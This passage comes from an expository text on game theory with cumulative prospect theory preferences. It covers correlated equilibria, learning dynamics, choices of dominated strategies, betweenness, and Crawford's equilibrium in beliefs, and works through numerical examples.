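- Neither player has an action that is weakly dominated by, or equivalent to, their other action.

An action is weakly dominated if the alternative never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. Two actions are equivalent if they always give the same payoff.

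Games that meet these conditions fall into three types. In a coordination game, each player wants to take the same action as the other, after relabelling the actions if necessary. In an anti-coordination game, each wants to take the opposite action. Both have two pure equilibria and one mixed equilibrium. In a competitive game, such as matching pennies, one player wants to match and the other to differ, so the only equilibrium is mixed. CPT cannot change a game's type, because increasing value functions preserve the order of sure payoffs.

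The last step is to show that each player is indifferent at only one probability. Weighting makes an action's value a curved function of q, and two curves could cross several times. A monotonicity lemma rules this out by showing that as Bo shifts probability from one action to the other, Ann's preference between her own actions shifts steadily in one direction.

In matching pennies this follows from stochastic dominance. A higher chance that Bo shows heads improves the lottery Ann gets from heads and worsens the one she gets from tails. The coordination game needs another argument, since a higher q improves the venture but leaves the safe job unchanged, and in other games it could improve both actions. For gains, the difference in value can always be written in a form like this:

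V(Joint) − V(Safe) = w⁺(q) · [v(100) − v(75)] + [1 − w⁺(q)] · [v(0) − v(75)].

The first bracket is positive and the second is negative. When q rises, weight moves from the negative bracket to the positive one, so the difference rises. The shape of the curve affects how fast the difference rises but cannot make it fall. Phade and Anantharam check each possible position of the reference point and show that the same reasoning holds when some payoffs are losses.

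In such a game, a player with CPT preferences therefore behaves like one who maximizes average money but faces different payoffs. In matching pennies, Ann acts as though the prize for two heads were $7.39 instead of $4. We cannot tell from the equilibrium of a single two-by-two game whether players weight probabilities, because a suitable change in the utility of the prizes would produce the same behaviour.

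Game A does not satisfy these conditions, because its venture has a chance move, and CPT reduced its equilibria from three to one. If the reference point moved with Bo's probabilities, Ann's value function would change as q rose, and the two values could cross more than once.

Weak dominance can produce a continuum of equilibria, and probability weighting can change its range. Suppose Ann earns 1 if both players show tails and nothing otherwise, while Bo earns 1 if both show heads and 4 if both show tails. If Bo shows heads, Ann earns nothing either way, so any mixture is a best response. Bo is willing to show heads if Ann is likely enough to do so. The minimum probability is 0.80 for a player who maximises average money, 0.77 with curvature alone and 0.88 under CPT. Every probability from that minimum up to one gives an equilibrium, so CPT shortens the range. Both players showing tails is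 also an equilibrium in all three cases.

### Recommendations from a mediator

For larger games, Phade and Anantharam study a broader concept, the correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a joint distribution that everyone knows and privately recommends to each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player wants to follow each recommendation they receive, given what it implies about the others' actions. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees green infers that the cross traffic sees red, and so wants to go.

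A Nash equilibrium is the special case of a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent, so a player's own recommendation gives no information about the others. Under expected utility, the conditions for following a recommendation are linear in the joint probabilities, so the correlated equilibria form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and any average of two of them is also a correlated equilibrium. In two-by-two games with fixed reference points, the set is still a convex polytope under CPT. It has five corners in coordination and anti-coordination games, three of which are the Nash equilibria. In competitive games it is a single point, the mixed Nash equilibrium.

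When a player faces more than two possible actions, the set may not be convex. *Learning in Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Preferences* (Phade and Anantharam, 2018) adapts an example of Keskin's. Ann chooses between a certain 1.99 and a risky action that pays 4.60, 3.30, 0 or 1, depending on which of four columns Bo picks. Bo is indifferent between the columns. Ann values money linearly and weights probabilities by w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^0.5], which gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.435.

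If Bo is equally likely to pick column 1 or column 3, the risky action offers an even chance of 4.60 and is worth 2.00. If he is equally likely to pick column 2 or column 4, it offers an even chance of 3.30 or 1 and is again worth 2.00. In both cases, Ann prefers it to the safe 1.99. If all four columns are equally likely, however, the risky action is worth only 1.985, so she prefers the safe one. The average of two equilibria is therefore not an equilibrium. This violates betweenness, because an even mixture of two lotteries is worse than either of them. The same happens with the 1992 curve. When the 4.60 and 3.30 are adjusted to keep the two original lotteries worth 2.00, the mixture is worth 1.97.

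### A set that splits in two

The set of correlated equilibria can even be disconnected, so that no continuous path within the set leads from one part to another. In an example from the 2017 paper, Ann chooses Top, Centre or Bottom and Bo chooses Red, Yellow or Green. Ann's payoffs are listed first.

| | Bo: Red | Bo: Yellow | Bo: Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Top** | 69, 10 | 61, 0 | 20, 10 |
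| **Ann: Centre** | 50, 0 | 60, 10 | 30, 0 |
| **Ann: Bottom** | 101, 0 | 41, 10 | 0, 0 |

Ann again values money linearly and uses the weighting curve with exponent 0.5. Bo maximises average money. The table gives the CPT value of each of Ann's actions for three beliefs about Bo's action when the mediator recommends Top to her. The chance of Red is 40% in all three.

| Chance of Yellow | Chance of Green | Top | Centre | Bottom |
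|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 38.81 | 37.68 | 38.78 |
| 5% | 55% | 39.85 | 39.96 | 39.81 |
| 10% | 50% | 40.90 | 40.89 | 40.87 |

Ann follows the recommendation to play Top if the chance of Yellow is 0% or 10%, but not if it is 5%. Yellow gives Centre its best payoff, and the weighting curve is so steep near zero that a 5% chance of that payoff gets a weight of 0.18. For Top, Yellow gives the middle payoff, and the same 5% gets a weight of only 0.03. As Yellow becomes more likely, the weight on Centre's best payoff grows more slowly, and by 10% Top is better again. Under expected utility, Top's advantage over Centre would change linearly with the chance of Yellow, so if Top were better at 0% and 10%, it would also be better at 5%.

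Top is Ann's best action when her beliefs about Bo's play lie in either of two separate regions. In any correlated equilibrium, the mediator must sometimes recommend Top, because otherwise Bo would always choose Yellow, and Ann's best response to Yellow is Top. Phade and Anantharam construct a correlated equilibrium for each region, both with Top recommended half the time. Any continuous path between them must cross the gap between the regions, where the distributions are not equilibria.

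The differences in value are small, and the split depends on strong weighting. With the 1992 curve and the same payoffs, Ann still rejects Top when the chances of Red and Yellow are 40% and 5%, but the two regions join at beliefs with about a 43% chance of Red. The example proves that a split is possible but doesn't show how often one would occur in practice.

Under prospect theory, the Nash equilibria of a finite game still lie on the boundary of the set of correlated equilibria, except in trivial games where no player's own action ever affects their payoff. If a Nash equilibrium leaves some action unused, it lies on the boundary of the set of all joint distributions, and therefore on the boundary of the set of correlated equilibria. If it uses every action, each player is indifferent between all of their actions. By the monotonicity lemma, a small shift in one player's beliefs can then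 make a recommended action worse than an alternative, so some distributions arbitrarily close to the equilibrium are not correlated equilibria. The direction of the shift depends only on how the payoffs rank, so the argument does not require the set of correlated equilibria to be convex.

### What players learn to do

Some kinds of learning also lead to correlated equilibrium. Suppose players repeat a game, and in each round they forecast what the others will do and choose the best action given that forecast. Their forecasts are calibrated if, over all the rounds with the same forecast, the others' actions occur with the forecast frequencies. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that if all players maximise expected utility and make calibrated forecasts, the overall frequencies of play converge to the set of correlated equilibria.

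When CPT players respond to calibrated forecasts, their long-run frequencies of play can settle outside the set of CPT correlated equilibria, as Phade and Anantharam show with the four-column game. Suppose Bo plays columns 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, repeatedly. Ann forecasts equal chances of columns 1 and 3 in odd rounds, and of columns 2 and 4 in even rounds. Her forecasts are calibrated, and she always takes the risky action because it is worth 2.00 under either forecast, while the safe action is worth 1.99. But the four columns are equally frequent over the long run, and against that mixture she would prefer the safe action. To justify Bo's cycle as well, Phade and Anantharam add a third player who gains by choosing the same column as Bo, so that each has a reason to match the other.

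Ann's forecasts divide the rounds into two groups, and she evaluates each group separately. A mediator can produce the same effect by telling her more than which action to take. If the mediator says "take the risk, Bo is choosing between columns 1 and 3" in some rounds and "take the risk, Bo is choosing between columns 2 and 4" in others, Ann always complies, but she refuses if told only "take the risk". Under expected utility, this extra detail never enlarges the set of possible equilibria, by the revelation principle, but that principle fails under CPT.

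Phade and Anantharam use the term "mediated CPT correlated equilibria" for the outcomes that are possible with arbitrary private signals. They prove that play among calibrated CPT players converges to this larger set. For almost all games, no smaller set has this guarantee, because every distribution in the set is the limit of some calibrated sequence of play. Players can be calibrated whatever the others do if they choose their forecasts partly at random.

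In two-by-two games with fixed reference points, the extra signals make no difference. In matching pennies with unequal prizes, the mixed Nash equilibrium is the only correlated equilibrium, so calibrated learning can only converge to it. If Ann and Bo both have CPT preferences and learn in this way, Bo ends up showing heads 12% of the time and Ann half the time.

Players can also learn from regret. Ann looks back at all the rounds in which she took a certain action and asks whether another action would have given her a better lottery over those rounds. Under expected utility, a player can always make such regrets vanish in the long run, whatever the others do. Under CPT, a player may have no strategy that guarantees this, but regrets vanish for all players exactly when play converges to the set of CPT correlated equilibria.

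The four-column game again provides the counterexample. Bo first tosses a coin to choose between columns 1 and 3, and continues until these rounds make up almost the whole history. To avoid regret, Ann must take the risky action in nearly all of them. Bo then tosses a coin between columns 2 and 4 until those rounds make up half the history. If Ann keeps taking the risky action, the rounds where she took it now contain all four columns equally often, and she regrets not taking the safe 1.99. If she switches to the safe action, the rounds where she took it contain only columns 2 and 4, and she regrets not taking the risk. Bo repeats the pattern with longer and longer stretches, so her regret keeps returning.

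## When players choose dominated strategies

Game theorists often simplify a game by deleting dominated actions before they look for its equilibria. One action dominates another if it pays more whatever the other players do. A mixture of actions can also dominate an action, if the mixture's average payoff is higher whatever the others do. Players who maximise average money never choose a dominated action, so deleting one removes no equilibria. If players instead follow cumulative prospect theory (CPT), deleting a dominated action can remove every equilibrium of the game.

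In the following game, Ann's payoffs come first.

| | Bo: Left | Bo: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Top** | 2.2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann: Middle** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann: Bottom** | 0, 1 | 2.2, 0 |

Neither Top nor Bottom dominates Middle, since each gives Ann nothing against one of Bo's actions. But if Ann tosses a coin to choose between Top and Bottom, she averages 1.1 whichever action Bo takes, so this mixture dominates Middle.

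Both kinds of dominance compare payoffs column by column. First-order stochastic dominance compares the probabilities of the payoffs, regardless of which of Bo's actions leads to each one. If one action pays more than another in every column, its lottery stochastically dominates the other's, whatever Bo's mixture, but the converse is false. If Bo plays Left 60% of the time, Top offers a 60% chance of 2.2 and Bottom only a 40% chance, so Top's lottery dominates Bottom's even though Bottom pays more against Right. When a mixture dominates an action, its lottery need not stochastically dominate the action's. For example, the coin toss dominates Middle, but it leaves Ann with nothing half the time, while Middle guarantees her 1.

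Under original prospect theory (PT), a person may prefer a stochastically dominated lottery, as in the earlier example with ten prizes just below 1. But in Metzger and Rieger's model of games, a PT player never chooses an action that another single action dominates. CPT respects stochastic dominance between lotteries, but a CPT player in the same model may choose an action that a mixture of actions dominates. Metzger and Rieger conclude that PT might be the better theory for games.

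### An equilibrium on a dominated action

Suppose Ann values money linearly, has a reference point of zero and weights probabilities by the 1992 curve for gains, with γ = 0.61. This linearity makes the expected-payoff and same-curvature benchmarks the same, so any change in the equilibria comes from probability weighting.

The benchmark has one equilibrium, in which Bo plays Left half the time and Ann splits evenly between Top and Bottom. At least one of Top and Bottom always averages 1.1 or more, so Middle is never a best response. The next table shows what each action is worth to Ann against Bo's even mixture.

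| How Ann values lotteries | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average money | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| CPT | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| PT, weighting each of Bo's actions separately | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Under CPT, a 50% chance of 2.2 is worth 0.421 × 2.2 = 0.93, and a certain payoff of 1 is worth 1, so Middle is Ann's best response. Bo earns nothing against Middle whatever he does, so he is willing to mix evenly. Ann playing Middle and Bo mixing evenly is therefore an equilibrium.

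Middle remains Ann's best response when Bo plays Left with a probability between about 44% and 56%, and each of these mixtures gives another equilibrium. There are no others, because if Bo were more likely to play Left, Ann would choose Top, and he would then do better with Right. If he were less likely to play Left, she would choose Bottom, and he would do better with Left. CPT replaces the game's single equilibrium with a continuum. Ann's average earnings fall from 1.1 to 1, and Bo's from 0.5 to 0.

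If an analyst deletes Middle at the start, leaving only Top and Bottom, the even mixtures are again the only equilibrium, even for a CPT player, but they are not an equilibrium of the full game.

The example works only if the prize is above 2, so that the coin toss dominates Middle, and below 2.38, so that Ann chooses Middle anyway under the 1992 curve. With a prize of 2.2, she chooses Middle only if γ is below about 0.69. If the value function is v(x) = x^0.88, the coin toss at the same prize has an average value of 1.0007, barely above Middle's 1. If the exponent were below 0.879, Middle would be a best response without any probability weighting, and ordinary risk aversion would explain the equilibrium.

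### Why the two theories come apart

When Bo mixes evenly, Metzger and Rieger's version of PT gives Left and Right a weight of 0.421 each, whichever action Ann is considering. So if an action or mixture has a higher average value than Middle in both columns, it also has a higher total when Ann multiplies each column's value by its weight and adds the results.

Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities without changing how Ann ranks her actions. A PT player in this model therefore behaves like an expected-utility maximiser with a distorted belief about the other players, so an action that is not a best response to any belief in the same-curvature benchmark cannot be a PT best response.

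A PT player may still choose an action that a mixture dominates in money, because the value function is curved. In an example from Metzger and Rieger, the prize is 3 instead of 2.2 and v(x) = √x. The coin toss has an average value of ½√3 = 0.87 in each column, less than the 1 from Middle, so the player chooses Middle. An expected-utility maximiser with the same curve would make the same choice. The example states a reference point of 1, but the calculation uses zero. With a reference point of 1, the result would hold only if losses counted more than 1.41 times as much as gains. In games where every payoff is a loss, the value function is convex, so PT players never choose an action that a mixture dominates in money.

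The PT result also requires a single weighting curve. With separate curves for gains and losses, a column's weight depends on whether Ann's action brings a gain or a loss there. Suppose Top pays 3 or −1, Bottom pays −1 or 3, and Middle always pays 0.98. A coin toss between Top and Bottom averages 1 in either column, which beats Middle. But if Ann thinks the columns are equally likely, then with linear value and the two 1992 curves, Middle is worth 0.82 under PT, while Top and Bottom are each worth only 0.81.

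Under CPT, the weights depend on how an action's payoffs rank. When Ann considers Top, Left is the good outcome and gets a weight of 0.42, which leaves 0.58 for Right. When she considers Bottom, Right is the good outcome, so Right gets 0.42 and Left gets 0.58. She values each action as though Bo were more likely to make the choice that is worse for her, so no single belief about Bo can explain both valuations.

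In this game, the difference between the theories comes down to one term. Against an even mixture, the CPT value of any of Ann's actions is

0.42 × (payoff against Left) + 0.42 × (payoff against Right) + 0.16 × (the lower of the two).

PT has only the first two terms. The third adds 0.16 to Middle, which guarantees 1, and nothing to Top or Bottom.

Researchers had already found similar effects when studying ambiguity, where players do not know the probabilities they face. In Choquet expected utility, a player gives each event a weight, but the weights of two mutually exclusive events need not add up to the weight of their union. If all payoffs are gains, CPT is a special case in which an event's weight is w⁺ applied to its probability. Ghirardato and Le Breton (2000) showed in *Choquet Rationality* that an option can be the best choice under some such weights even if it is not the best choice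 under any ordinary probabilities.

Dominiak and Schipper (2019), in *Common Belief in Choquet Rationality and Ambiguity Attitudes*, provide an exact test for such options. For every set of actions the opponents might take, the analyst adds a column containing each action's lowest payoff over that set. An action is never a best response, for any Choquet weights, exactly when a mixture dominates it in the enlarged table. Ann's payoffs then look like this:

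| | Left | Right | Left or Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Coin toss between Top and Bottom | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

The coin toss no longer dominates Middle, because the new column averages the two actions' lowest payoffs, which are both zero. Middle would pass the test however large the prize, because the test allows any Choquet weights, including ones pessimistic enough to make Ann prefer a sure 1. A particular weighting curve limits how large the prize can be. For the 1992 curve, the limit is 2.38.

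That limit matters for the example Metzger and Rieger use to show that CPT players can choose an action that a mixture dominates. The prize is again 3, and value is linear. A CPT player prefers Middle to the coin toss if the weights of Left and Right add up to less than 2/3. Metzger and Rieger set γ = 1/3, give the sum for an even mixture as (1/2)^(1/3), and state that this is below 2/3. But (1/2)^(1/3) is 0.79, which would make the coin toss worth 1.19 and reverse the conclusion. The exponent is a misprint or a slip, and the correct sum is (1/2)^(4/3) = 0.40. The coin toss is therefore worth 0.60, and the player does prefer Middle.

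The example therefore holds only if the player distorts probabilities much more than people usually do. For a prize of 3, γ must be below about 0.47. With the usual 0.61, the coin toss is worth 1.26, and the player rejects Middle. If the prize is 2.2, the player chooses the dominated strategy even with the usual γ.

### A value function that is not zero at the reference point

Metzger and Rieger also make the stronger claim that CPT players may choose an action that another single action dominates. In their example, a player we call Ann has a reference point of 7. One action pays her 5 whatever Bo does. Another pays her 6 if Bo plays Left and 7 if he plays Right, so it is always better by at least 1. They set v(x) = x and use the 1992 weighting formula with γ = 1/2, which gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.354.

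Suppose Bo mixes evenly. The first action brings a loss in either case, so the weights add up to one and it is worth 5. For the second action, 6 counts as a loss and 7 as a gain, so each gets a weight of 0.354, and the action is worth 0.354 × 13 = 4.60. Ann appears to prefer the action that always pays less. (The game also has a third action, paying 8 or 7, which is worth 7.35. She would choose that one if she could, so the example concerns her ranking of the other two.)

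CPT requires the value function to be zero at the reference point, but v(7) = 7. Changing the function to v(x) = x − 7 corrects this and leaves its slope the same.

| Value function | Pays 5 for certain | Pays 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|
| v(x) = x | 5.00 | 4.60 |
| v(x) = x − 7 | −2.00 | −0.35 |

The preference reverses, and Ann chooses the better action. Under expected utility, subtracting a constant from the utility function never affects a choice, because the probabilities add up to one. CPT multiplies the constant by the total weight, which is 1 for the first action and 0.71 for the second. Subtracting 7 therefore lowers the first action's value by 7 and the second's by 4.95.

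The original value function can also make an action worth less when one of its payoffs rises. If the second action paid 6.99 instead of 7 against Right, both of its payoffs would be losses, the weights would add up to one, and the action would be worth 6.64. Raising the payoff to 7 turns that loss into a gain and lowers the action's value to 4.60.

*An Axiomatization of Cumulative Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk* (Chateauneuf and Wakker, 1999) defines CPT with v(0) = 0, where outcomes are measured from the status quo. The preferences then determine the value function up to multiplication by a positive number, so a constant cannot be added to it. The paper also proves that preferences follow CPT with a continuous value function exactly when they satisfy four conditions, including stochastic dominance. A formula that leads Ann to choose 5 over a lottery between 6 and 7 violates stochastic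 dominance, so it is not CPT.

Phade and Anantharam cite a related property from Chateauneuf and Wakker, that a lottery becomes strictly better whenever one of its possible outcomes improves. Raising a dominated action's payoffs to those of the action that dominates it therefore always raises its CPT value, as long as the reference point is fixed and the value function is zero there.

Metzger and Rieger make four assumptions about the value function. They do not assume that it is zero at the reference point, although the standard power function, which they give as the prototype, has this property. Without this assumption, their proof that CPT players avoid dominated actions works only if the payoffs are all gains or all losses, or if the weights add up to nearly one. With the assumption, neither restriction is necessary. Di Gaetano and colleagues likewise found that a dominant action in a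 two-by-two game remains the best choice under CPT, whatever the weighting function, even for players who also weight their own mixing probabilities.

### PT or CPT for games

With the value function corrected, both theories rule out any action that another single action dominates. They differ only when a mixture of actions dominates an action and no single action does. Metzger and Rieger regard choosing such an action as irrational, but it is hard to call Ann's choice of Middle irrational. Even if she could commit to the coin toss, she would be giving up a sure 1 for an even chance of 2.2 or nothing, and many people would decline that trade.

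She violates the independence axiom, which CPT gives up. Epstein's *Preference, Rationalizability and Equilibrium* (1997) suggests that many economists would see monotonicity as more basic to rationality than the sure-thing principle, a close relative of that axiom. By this standard, CPT keeps the more important requirement, monotonicity.

PT's advantage also depends on Metzger and Rieger's extension of the theory, which weights each of Bo's actions separately. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version does not weight a gain that is certain, so Middle is worth 1, as under CPT. With the same weighting curves, the 1979 formula and CPT's 1992 formula agree on every lottery with at most two outcomes, so a player who follows the original theory also chooses Middle in this game.

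That rule doesn't prevent PT players from choosing stochastically dominated lotteries in games. Suppose one action pays Ann 10 if Bo takes a particular action, which he does half the time. Another pays her 9 if he takes any of four other actions, each of which he takes 10% of the time. In all other cases she gets nothing. A 50% chance of 10 is better than a 40% chance of 9. But with linear value and the 1992 curve, the first action is worth 4.2 to a PT player and the second 6.7, because each 10% chance gets a weight of 0.186. If the analyst recorded Bo's four actions as one, the second would be worth only 3.3 and Ann would choose the first. PT's predictions therefore depend on how finely the analyst divides up the opponents' actions, while CPT's do not.

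Metzger and Rieger cite experiments by Michael Birnbaum and colleagues in which people regularly chose stochastically dominated lotteries, a pattern that PT can explain but CPT cannot. This supports PT as a description of behaviour, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that PT is better because its players avoid dominated actions.

Insurance is a harder case for the separate-weighting rule. Suppose Ann can hide 100 dollars in any of twenty places, and Bo can search one of them and keep what he finds. She can also rent a safe for 7 dollars. Hiding the money at random costs her 5 dollars on average wherever Bo searches, so it dominates renting the safe. If Bo is equally likely to search each place, every hiding place carries a 5% chance of losing 100 dollars. Under CPT with the 1992 parameters, that chance is as bad as a sure loss of 8.26 dollars, so Ann would rent the safe. The median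 student's answer in the 1992 study was close to this figure. Bo finds nothing wherever he searches when Ann uses the safe, so he is willing to search at random. Ann renting the safe and Bo searching at random is therefore a CPT equilibrium.

A PT player who weights each of Bo's actions separately would pay at most 3.32 dollars for the safe. The fee is a loss in all twenty columns, so it gets twenty equal weights, while the loss of 100 dollars gets only one. The overweighting of small probabilities therefore cancels out, and the convex value function alone makes the player willing to gamble. Weighting actions separately stops PT players from choosing dominated actions, but it also stops them from overpaying for insurance, one of the habits that prospect theory was meant to explain.

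Metzger and Rieger's version of PT is still easier to work with. An analyst can convert the payoffs into values and then delete every action that a single action or a mixture dominates, just as under expected utility. For CPT players, the analyst can safely delete actions that another single action dominates. If all payoffs are gains or all are losses, the analyst can also delete any action that fails Dominiak and Schipper's test, without estimating anyone's weighting curve.

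## Deliberate randomisation and games with no equilibrium

In a mixed-action equilibrium, a player's mixture describes what the other players believe she will do, and nobody has to randomise. But a player can also randomise deliberately. In matching pennies, Ann might hand her choice to a machine that picks heads half the time, without knowing what it will pick. Phade and Anantharam call this a black-box strategy.

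Under expected utility, both readings give the same equilibria. If Ann is indifferent between heads and tails, she is also indifferent between either of them and any machine that picks one of them at random. Under cumulative prospect theory (CPT), she may value the machine more or less than either action.

In matching pennies with prizes of 4 dollars and 1 dollar, Bo shows heads with probability 0.12 in the mixed-action equilibrium under the 1992 parameters, and heads and tails are each worth 0.69 to Ann. If Ann instead lets a machine show heads for her half the time, and Bo plays as before, she has a 6% chance of 4 dollars and a 44% chance of 1 dollar. This lottery is worth 0.76 to her because she overweights the small chance of the large prize. A machine that shows heads about a third of the time is worth slightly more, 0.77.

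If Ann can use such a machine, the mixed-action equilibrium is therefore not a black-box equilibrium. Bo is willing to mix only if Ann shows heads half the time, and the half-and-half machine is her best choice only when Bo shows heads with probability 0.14, so these two choices together form a black-box equilibrium.

### Betweenness

The independence axiom implies betweenness, which rules out a mixture that is better or worse than both of its parts. Some theories satisfy betweenness but not independence.

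Phade and Anantharam use a player called Alice to show how CPT can violate it. Her first action gives her a 34% chance of 20,000 dollars, and her second a 17% chance of 30,000. A randomising device could also choose for her, picking the second action with probability 1/17, which would give her a 32% chance of 20,000 dollars and a 1% chance of 30,000. Her reference point is zero, her value function is x^0.8 and her weighting function is w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^0.6].

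| | Chance of 30,000 | Chance of 20,000 | CPT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 0% | 34% | 969 |
| Second action | 17% | 0% | 932 |
| Device | 1% | 32% | 1,039 |

The device lowers Alice's chance of winning anything from 34% to 33%, which barely changes the weight she gives that chance (0.351 to 0.345). But it also gives her a 1% chance of the larger prize, which she weights at 0.082.

Phade and Anantharam value the device at about 1,023 because they weight a 32% chance of winning at least 20,000 dollars, when the device offers 33%. This error doesn't affect the ranking, but it does affect which device is best. Alice's ideal device picks the second action about 15% of the time, not 4% as they report. The violation doesn't depend on their choice of curve. With the 1992 parameters, the two actions are worth 2,068 and 2,099, and the device is worth 2,181.

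CPT can also make a mixture worse than both of its parts, as in the earlier four-column game.

Phade and Anantharam prove that CPT preferences satisfy betweenness only if they are expected-utility preferences. Their proof compares two lotteries over a large gain, a small gain and the reference point. Lottery A offers a chance P₁ of the large gain and a total chance P₂ of winning either gain. Lottery B offers only the large gain, with a probability Q between P₁ and P₂. For any such probabilities, there are gains that make A and B equally good.

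As a mixture shifts from A to B, the chance of the large gain rises from P₁ to Q, and the chance of winning something falls from P₂ to Q. Betweenness requires the total value to stay constant throughout. So when the weight on the first chance has risen halfway from w(P₁) to w(Q), the weight on the second must have fallen halfway from w(P₂) to w(Q), and likewise for every other fraction. Because this must hold for all P₁, Q and P₂, w(½) must equal ½. By the same argument, the value of w at the midpoint of any smaller interval is the average of its values at the ends. The only continuous curve with this property is the straight line w(p) = p. The proof for losses is the same.

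People violate betweenness in both directions. *Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990) reviews the early experiments. In one, Clyde Coombs and Lily Huang asked people to rank two lotteries and a mixture of the two. About 45% of the observations were inconsistent with betweenness. Of these, 59% fitted a liking for mixtures and 41% a dislike. Three later experiments also found a roughly even split.

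### A player who never mixes

Whether a player likes or dislikes mixtures affects whether an equilibrium exists. The standard proof still works if a player likes mixtures, in the sense of never ranking a mixture below both of its parts, because the set of best responses is then convex and Kakutani's theorem applies. Crawford points out that John von Neumann's 1928 theorem on two-player zero-sum games assumed only this condition.

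A dislike of mixtures can leave a game with no equilibrium. Crawford's example is a zero-sum game in which a and b are positive and Ann's payoffs are listed first.

| | Bo: heads | Bo: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: heads** | a, −a | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: tails** | 0, 0 | 0 + b, −b |

Ann wants the coins to match and Bo wants them to differ, so there is no pure equilibrium. If one player chooses a definite action, the other's only best reply is also a definite action, so both players must mix in any equilibrium. But a player who strictly dislikes mixtures will not mix two different lotteries, even if they are equally good. The game therefore has no equilibrium if either player has this preference.

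Suppose a is 4 and b is 1. Bo maximises average money, while Ann values money linearly from a reference point of zero and has the weighting function w(p) = p². This curve unrealistically underweights every probability, but it makes the arithmetic easy. If Bo shows heads with probability 1/3, heads is worth 4 × 1/9 = 0.44 to Ann, and tails is worth 1 × 4/9 = 0.44. Bo will mix only if Ann shows heads 20% of the time. A machine that shows heads for her at that rate is worth 0.37 to Ann, less than either heads or tails, so she refuses to use it.

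The exception is when a and b are equal. If Bo shows heads half the time, Ann wins the same prize with probability ½ whatever she does, so mixing does not change her lottery. The same is true for Bo, so both players mixing evenly is an equilibrium for any preferences over lotteries. Crawford calls such games extremely rare. A zero-sum game has this property only if every payoff appears equally often in each row and equally often in each column.

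Waldner and colleagues simulate a version of Crawford's game with a = 2 and b = −1. Because b is negative, heads always pays Ann more than tails, so the game has a pure equilibrium in which she shows heads and Bo shows tails. Waldner and colleagues found that all their simulated players settled on pure strategies, and they take this as support for Crawford's result. But the simulation cannot test that result, because this version of the game has a pure equilibrium for every kind of player.

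### Equilibrium in beliefs

Crawford's remedy is to drop an implicit requirement of Nash's definition, that players must be as uncertain about their own choices as their opponents are. In an equilibrium in beliefs, each player's belief about the other is a probability distribution over the other's best replies, which can be pure or mixed depending on that player's preferences.

In the example, Ann believes that Bo will show heads with probability 1/3, and Bo believes that Ann will show heads with probability 1/5. Given these beliefs, heads and tails are both best replies for each player, so the beliefs are consistent with rational play. Ann knows which side she will show. If both players instead maximised expected payoff, both probabilities would be 1/5.

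Crawford proves that every finite game has an equilibrium in beliefs if the players' preferences are continuous. He replaces each player's preferences with similar ones that fill the gaps between best replies. The altered game has a Nash equilibrium by the usual theorem, and its mixtures are equilibrium beliefs in the original game. If no player dislikes mixtures, there are no gaps to fill, and equilibrium in beliefs coincides with Nash equilibrium.

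Earlier work had already interpreted mixed strategies this way. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) analyses what players must know about one another for their beliefs to form an equilibrium. In the simplest case, rational players who know each other's choices must be at a Nash equilibrium, because each choice is optimal given the others. *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* (Volij, 1996) extends this analysis to a large class of preferences outside expected utility.

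If players dislike mixtures and every action remains in use, a small change in Ann's payoffs affects an equilibrium in beliefs as it would an ordinary mixed equilibrium. The probabilities of Bo's actions change but Ann's do not, because hers only have to keep Bo indifferent. If players like mixtures, Crawford shows that both players' probabilities can change.

### Sticking to the device's choice

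Alice's device helps her only if she commits to its choice. Suppose it picks the second action. She values that action at 932 and the first at 969, so she would rather switch. If she can switch, she will always end up with the first action, and the device is useless to her. She needs a way to commit, such as a trusted person who carries out the device's choice without consulting her again.

If she can't commit to the device's choice, her preferences can lose her money. She would pay a small fee to use the device because she values it at 1,039. If it picked the first action, she would accept the result, and if it picked the second, she would switch. Either way, she would have paid for the first action when she could have chosen it for free. Crawford cites a related argument by Jerry Green, who showed that people who like mixtures can be led to accept a series of gambles that leaves them plainly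 worse off. People who dislike mixtures avoid this loss because they never want the device.

Mark Machina questioned whether people must reconsider in this way when they choose soon after randomising. Crawford notes that if they do not reconsider, players can keep to the result of the randomisation without any special means of commitment.

In 1991, Eddie Dekel, Zvi Safra and Uzi Segal studied dynamic consistency in games whose players may care about the order in which uncertainty is resolved. According to Di Gaetano and colleagues' summary of this work, whether a Nash equilibrium exists depends on whether players see themselves as moving first or second.

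Ann's preferences in Crawford's game show why this could matter. Suppose she evaluates a two-stage lottery by valuing each second-stage lottery and then treating those values as prizes. Bo shows heads with probability 1/3, and Ann's machine shows heads with probability 1/5.

If she thinks of her machine as moving first, it gives her one of two lotteries, each worth 0.44, so the machine is also worth 0.44 and she is willing to use it. If she thinks of Bo as moving first, she values the machine separately for each of his choices. It is worth 0.04 × 4 = 0.16 if he has shown heads and 0.64 × 1 = 0.64 if he has shown tails. A 2/3 chance of 0.64 instead of 0.16 is worth 0.16 + (4/9)(0.48) = 0.37, which is less than 0.44, so she refuses to use the machine. The players move simultaneously in both cases, but the game has an equilibrium only in the first.

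### Four kinds of equilibrium

Phade and Anantharam define four kinds of equilibrium, depending on whether players can commit to randomising devices and whether opponents know exactly what each player has chosen.

| Equilibrium | Each player chooses | The others know | Always exists under expected utility | Always exists under CPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | An action | The action | No | No |
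| Mixed-action | An action | The probability of each action | Yes | Yes |
| Black-box | A device | The device | Yes | No |
| Mixed black-box | A device | The probability of each device | Yes | Yes |

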